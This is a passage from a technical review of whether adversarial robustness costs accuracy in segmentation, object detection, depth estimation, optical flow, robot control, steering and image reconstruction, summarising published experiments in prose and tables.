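The loss seems to be larger on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Croce and colleagues give no normally trained baseline for this dataset, but one of their adversarially trained networks failed to become robust and is a rough substitute. It had 73.4% pixel accuracy and 36.4% mIoU, compared with 70.5% and 31.7% for the robust network. Under attack at 4/255, the robust network's scores fell to 55.5% and 17.2%. Robust classifiers likewise lose more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

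Some earlier segmentation networks appeared to avoid the trade-off because researchers had tested them with attacks that were too weak. An attack on a segmentation network has to change more than 100,000 pixel labels at once. With the usual cross-entropy loss, pixels that are already misclassified produce the largest gradients, so they dominate the attack even though changing them further achieves nothing. Croce and colleagues' test, SEA, combines three attacks that reduce or ignore those pixels' influence. It starts each attack at twice the permitted limit and then shrinks the perturbation. SEA cut the pixel accuracy of one published defence, DDC-AT, from 92.8% on unaltered images to 0.2% at a limit of only 2/255.

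*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) likewise found that DDC-AT and two similar methods had no robustness, and that they performed almost identically to an ordinary network on unaltered images. The share of adversarial images in training mattered most, much more than the choice between two network designs.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Nearly all the segmentation models failed completely under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, the segmentation models that were more accurate on unaltered images were also clearly more robust. Detectors showed a weak positive correlation between accuracy and robustness under ℓ∞ attacks. These correlations conflict with the idea that more accurate models are less robust, but they compare different designs and do not measure how much accuracy any one model would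 lose through robust training.

### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class, so it combines classification with regression. The usual score, average precision, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. In the version called AP50, a box counts as correct if its class is right and its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

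In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked two detectors on PASCAL VOC with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. One attack targeted the classes and another targeted the box positions. The table gives AP50.

| Detector and training | Unaltered | Attack on classes | Attack on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
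| SSD, adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| SSD, adversarial, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Adversarial training lowered both detectors' scores by more than 21 points. The drop shrank to 10.7 points for Faster R-CNN and 18.0 for SSD when training started from a robust ImageNet backbone and used a new optimiser and a faster form of adversarial training. About half of Faster R-CNN's original drop therefore came from how it was trained. This fits the explanation based on limited data, because VOC has only 16,551 training images, while ImageNet has more than a million.

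Even the smaller losses exceed the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' classifier lost on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. But the scores measure different things, and a detector has to find several objects of different sizes in one picture. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) also found a large loss on MS-COCO, a harder collection. Robust training lowered an SSD detector's score from 39.8 to 27.8 on unaltered images and raised it from 2.8 to 16.5 under a 20-step attack with a limit of eight pixel steps.

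One defence for object detectors also seemed to sacrifice almost no accuracy. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reported a loss of at most 2.7 points on VOC and scores above 40 under attack. Li and colleagues retested a detector they call AARD, evidently the same one, using its published code and weights and changing only the attack's step size. The detector scored 75.4 on unaltered images, but when they attacked its class predictions it scored 0.7, less than an ordinary SSD.

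The two attacks also allow a rare comparison between predicting a class and predicting a quantity within one network. The robust Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 51.8 when the attack targeted box positions and 32.2 when it targeted classes. Part of this difference comes from the metric, since AP50 penalizes every wrong class but not moderate errors in a box's position.

### Depth from a single image

A monocular depth network estimates distances from a single picture. The picture alone does not determine these distances, since a nearby toy car can look just like a real car further away. The network therefore relies on learned clues, which an adversary can manipulate.

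Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, showed how fragile ordinary depth networks are. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02, or about five of the 255 steps in pixel value, they made the network Monodepth2 place a whole street scene 10% closer or further away, to within about half a percent. Other perturbations removed individual cars from the estimated scene. When they showed 28 people 20 perturbed images among 40 pairs, each person noticed only one on average. Adversarial training weakened the attack, but they did not report how it affected estimates for unaltered images.

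*Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) gives both sides of the comparison for Monodepth2 and a second network, DepthHints. The researchers pasted pictures of objects such as cars into street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, and the adversary could change only the object. They compared three kinds of adversarial training:

- Self-supervised training uses the estimated depths to rebuild one camera view from another and penalises any mismatch. The depths come from the attacked image, but the rebuilt view has to match the unaltered one.
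- Supervised training uses estimated depths as the target, in place of measured distances.
- Contrastive training teaches the first part of the network to produce similar features for attacked and unaltered images, without considering depth.

The table gives average figures in metres. The attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, about 25/255.

| Training | Monodepth2: error, unaltered | Monodepth2: shift under attack | DepthHints: error, unaltered | DepthHints: shift under attack |
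|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.125 | 11.68 | 2.021 | 6.44 |
| Self-supervised | 2.169 | 1.38 | 2.120 | 1.21 |
| Supervised | 2.153 | 1.64 | 2.019 | 1.76 |
| Contrastive | 3.217 | 2.66 | 3.928 | 1.74 |

Self-supervised adversarial training raised the error on unaltered images by 2% for Monodepth2 and 5% for DepthHints. Supervised training raised it by 1% for Monodepth2 and left it almost unchanged for DepthHints, yet it removed most of the shift under attack. Contrastive training nearly doubled DepthHints' error without making it more robust than the best alternative did, so that large loss of accuracy comes from the training method.

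This comparison favors robust training more than the usual object recognition test does. The adversary could change only part of the scene, so the network could still use fine detail elsewhere. Training a network to resist perturbations of the whole image might reduce accuracy more. The figures under attack also measure how far the network's estimate moved from its estimate before the attack, so they exclude any error it already had.

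### Optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. Error is usually measured as the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and true motion. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) found that changing a patch covering less than 1% of the image could disturb the estimates far outside the patch. Encoder–decoder networks, which compress the images and then expand them into a motion map, were very sensitive to the attack. Pyramid networks, which estimate the motion at a coarse scale and then refine it, were less sensitive. Older methods without neural networks resisted the attack.

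*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) traced this weakness partly to the aperture problem. Through a small window, an edge sliding along its own length appears not to move, so a network has to work out the motion from surrounding areas. Poor choices in network design made the problem worse. Correcting them made the networks robust to patches, so their vulnerability to patch attacks was not an inevitable result of estimating motion.

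*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) reports a trade-off for perturbations spread over the whole image. It compared five networks on KITTI and on Sintel, an animated film. The attack was designed to make the networks estimate zero motion everywhere while changing the colour values by about 0.5% on average. RAFT and GMA, the most accurate networks, were among the least robust, and SpyNet, the least accurate, was the most robust.

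The same paper also searched, for each network, for a single perturbation that would work on every pair of KITTI frames. These perturbations moved SpyNet's estimates by 2.25 pixels on average, RAFT's by 3.52 and GMA's by 3.81. The one made for RAFT also moved GMA's estimates by 3.95 pixels, but SpyNet's by only 0.46. RAFT and GMA may therefore both rely on fine patterns that SpyNet does not use, much as accurate classifiers rely on non-robust features.

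This is a correlation among five ordinary networks of different designs, none of which had a robustly trained counterpart. It resembles the correlation Su and colleagues found for 18 image classifiers. As in the depth study, the attack score measures how far the network's estimate shifts from its original one, which favours a network that is inaccurate but stable. SpyNet could have a larger total error under attack than RAFT and still rank as more robust.

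### A robot that follows people

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, judged robust training by how well a robot worked. The robot followed a person at a distance of about a metre, and that person switched it on and off with gestures. One network classified camera images as "idle", "enable" or "disable". Another used 541 distance readings from a laser scanner to select one of seven movements. Both networks are classifiers, although the second controls motors.

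For the gestures, they trained the last few layers of a ResNet-50 against FGSM perturbations of zero, one or two pixel steps.

| Limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Misread gestures in seven trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | not attacked (99.7% unaltered) | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

When the limit was one step, the robot misread no more gestures than before, despite the lower validation accuracy. At two steps, it misread nine times as many, although people cannot see a change that small. Lechner and colleagues therefore concluded that current methods could not make a robot's classifier usefully robust.

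Training at two steps produced barely any robustness, so the experiment does not show that such robustness must reduce accuracy. About 45% of the images in the full dataset show the idle gesture, so a network that always answered "idle" would probably score above 32.5%. Training only the last layers may explain the low robustness, since the features they receive from earlier layers are easy to disturb.

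For the laser network, safety rules replaced small perturbations. Level 1 forbids forward movement if three neighbouring laser rays measure less than 20 centimetres, whatever the other rays measure between 0 and 3 metres. Level 2 applies the rule to a single ray, and level 3 also extends the range of the other readings to 4 metres. The training method calculates bounds on the network's output, so it can prove that the network obeys the rule.

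The ordinary network had 84.7% validation accuracy and completed all seven navigation trials, but an altered scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Networks trained at levels 1, 2 and 3 were immune to this, but they were less accurate (76.8%, 73.4% and 53.2%) and completed fewer trials (five, four and none). The failures at levels 1 and 2 all occurred while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers.

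Lechner and colleagues assume that the safety rules never contradict the correct command. A perfect controller would then obey the rules and complete every trial, so the trade-off occurs in practice but is not inevitable. The calculated bounds can also overestimate the worst case, and training then penalises the network for violations that cannot happen.

### Do newer methods change the verdict?

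In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues repeated the two tasks with newer methods and added a driving task, training 456 models in all. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger penalties on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also disturbs the network's weights during training.

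This time they trained every layer of the gesture networks. The table gives accuracy on a new set of unaltered images, then accuracy on the validation images under an iterative version of FGSM limited to eight steps.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% / 2.3% | 94.1% / 0.8% | 85.9% / 20.8% |
| Adversarial, limit 2 | 76.0% / 55.3% | 83.3% / 48.0% | 89.6% / 67.1% |
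| Adversarial, limit 4 | 68.6% / 77.0% | 75.2% / 72.3% | 71.0% / 77.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 51.8% / 60.7% | 41.1% / 43.9% | 47.2% / 58.0% |
| Adversarial with AWP, limit 8 | 41.4% / 47.6% | 66.6% / 61.4% | 88.9% / 89.7% |

Robust accuracy sometimes exceeds standard accuracy here only because the two columns were measured on different images. Several networks also learned nothing at the largest limit. They scored near 41%, which a network would get by always answering "idle", so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust.

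ViT-Large is the exception to the general loss of accuracy. With AWP, it was far more robust than its ordinary version and three points more accurate on unaltered images, though results varied by about that much between repeated runs. It was still 5.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, the much smaller ViT-Small. The ordinary ViT-Large may have done poorly because the dataset had only about 2,000 images, and adversarial training may have reduced its overfitting.

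In the table, ResNet-50 trained at a limit of four lost 24.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 74.7 under attack. As a comparison of accuracies, this does not support the abstract's claim that the damage to ordinary accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". Lechner and colleagues make a narrower comparison elsewhere in the paper, where they report that the newer methods improved the trade-off by single-digit amounts, while adversarial training itself reduced accuracy by roughly ten times as much.

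Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If the two sets of images are comparable, the robust ResNet-50 would make fewer mistakes than the ordinary one only if at least a quarter of all images were attacked. For ViT-Large with AWP compared with the ordinary ViT-Small, the threshold is about one image in 18. A robot that rarely meets an adversary would do better with the ordinary network, unless mistakes under attack are much more harmful than other mistakes.

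Accuracy on the laser task improved little. At safety level 2, enlarging the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million weights raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5%, while an ordinary network of the larger size reached 85.2%.

### Steering a simulated car

The new driving task in the 2022 study is a regression problem in which a network estimates the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image, and a simulator steers the car accordingly. Lechner and colleagues trained networks with limits from zero to eight steps and ran each one 400 times, half in the summer and winter conditions seen in training and half in autumn or at night.

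Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. When adversarial training used the larger perturbation limits, no network could drive safely, though a larger convolutional network and a vision transformer crashed less often than the basic design. Adversarial training also made driving in unfamiliar conditions much worse, especially in autumn.

The crash counts come from runs without an attack, so they measure how much robust training harms normal driving but not how much it helps under attack. They can also exaggerate a small loss of accuracy, because a steering error moves the car and changes the next image. Once the car has drifted towards the edge, the network may receive images unlike those it was trained on. When a depth network is tested on separate photographs, its errors don't affect later images.

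### Accuracy and stability in image reconstruction

Image reconstruction recovers a picture from an incomplete or distorted measurement, for example by removing blur. An accurate method has to restore detail that the measurement has almost erased. Even in a simple calculation, this can conflict with stability, which requires that the method not magnify small errors in the measurement.

Suppose a scene contains fine stripes that vary in brightness by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a blur reduces this variation to 0.01. To restore the stripes exactly, a program has to multiply the variation in the blurred picture by ten. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can add stripes of strength 0.031, and the program turns them into false stripes of strength 0.31.

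| Amplification of the stripes | Error without an attack | Largest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 times | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| None (stripes removed) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The faint stripes act like low-variance inputs in linear regression. Coarse shapes survive the blur almost unchanged and need little amplification, so the trade-off mainly affects fine detail. A deep network might reduce the trade-off by using context. If the coarse shapes show a brick wall, the network could infer the brick pattern without relying on the faint traces, although it would sometimes add detail that was not there.

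Denoising usually needs less amplification than deblurring. Replacing each pixel with the average of nine neighbouring pixels cuts independent noise to a third and never enlarges an ℓ∞ perturbation, but it also blurs edges. A more accurate denoiser has to distinguish faint lines from noise, and a small perturbation could make it mistake one for the other. These calculations show how a trade-off can arise but do not measure how much accuracy a trained deblurring or denoising network would lose.

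### Training image derivatives

Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, reports both high accuracy and robustness for a different kind of reconstruction, in which a network finds the corners of a cube from a 41-by-41-pixel image. The cube can shift and turn in six independent ways. Because a program draws the images, it can also calculate the image derivatives, which are the rates at which each pixel changes as the cube moves.

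Avrutskiy first trained networks to match both the corner positions and how fast they change as the cube moves. For a network with 4 million weights, this lowered the test error from 0.43% to 0.075% of the normal variation in the coordinates. Training to match second derivatives as well lowered it to 0.021%. These networks remained fragile. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 0.02 could cancel most of the first improvement.

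The robust version uses a different definition of the correct answer. For any altered image, the correct answer is the cube whose picture is closest to it in ℓ2 distance. If a perturbation happens to resemble a small movement of the cube, the network should report that movement. If it looks like no possible movement, the output should stay the same. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in which to change the image.
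2. Calculate how the closest cube would move.
3. Penalise the network if its output changes at a different rate.

Conventional robust training is meant to keep the output constant in every direction, so the network ignores real movements too. Avrutskiy used training on noisy images as the conventional baseline and measured vulnerability as the rate at which the error grows along the worst direction, per unit of ℓ2 length. With 4 million weights, the noise-trained network had an error of 2.47% and a vulnerability of 18.3%, while the new method reached 0.77% and 14.0%. With 20 million weights, the new method reached 0.46% and 7.9%. Making the noise-trained network larger did not help.

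The trade-off has shrunk but not disappeared. At 4 million weights, the robust network's error is 0.77%, about ten times that of the fragile network trained with first derivatives. Avrutskiy also notes that the trade-off can still be adjusted within each network. One extra pass of accuracy training cut the largest network's error from 1.54% to 0.46% but raised its vulnerability from 7.5% to 7.9%.

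The setting also leaves out most of what makes photographs difficult. It has one known object with no background, texture or shadows, and the range of positions avoids views in which different orientations look identical. The closest cube is easy to calculate, but nobody can calculate the closest possible photograph of a street. The method therefore suits tasks where a program can generate every possible image from a few numbers. Avrutskiy suggests using it to recover the shapes of tiny crystals from X-ray patterns. The study measures vulnerability only for very small perturbations, and it does not compare the method with PGD training or test it with PGD at a fixed perturbation limit.

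### Classes, quantities and steep answers

The table compares the tasks by the kind of output and by how the correct answer changes as the scene or measurement changes slightly.

| Task | Output | How the correct answer changes | Measured cost of robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, VOC, 4/255 | Class | Jumps at object edges | 1.3 to 2.0 points of mIoU |
| Detection, VOC, 8/255 | Class and position | Class jumps, position moves smoothly | 10.7 to 21.9 points of AP50 |
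| Gestures, training limits 2 and 4, without AWP | Class | Jumps between gestures | From a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4 across ResNet-50, ViT-Small and ViT-Large |
| Depth, attack on one object | Quantity | Smooth on surfaces, jumps at edges | Error up to 5% higher, except with contrastive training |
| Optical flow | Quantity | Smooth on surfaces, jumps at edges | No comparison with robust training |
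| Steering | Quantity | Mostly smooth | More crashes, but no results under attack |
| Corners of a cube | Quantity | Smooth | Error about ten times higher |
| Deblurring | Quantity | Smooth but steep for fine detail | Calculation only |

Whether a network outputs a class or a quantity does not predict how much accuracy it loses. Segmentation networks assign classes and lose little. The cube network estimates quantities, and its error rises a great deal in relative terms but is still below 1%. The training method often affects the loss in accuracy as much as the task does. A robust backbone halved the loss in accuracy for one detector, and a depth network lost either 5% or 94% depending on its training objective.

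Smoothness helps only if the correct answer also changes slowly, as an image's average colour does. In deblurring, the exact answer is smooth, but its fine detail changes ten times as fast as the measurement in the example above. Bahmani's condition for regression measures this steepness as how far a permitted perturbation can move an accurate prediction. For depth, flow and steering, nobody has established how steep the most accurate possible predictor has to be, because existing measurements describe particular trained networks.
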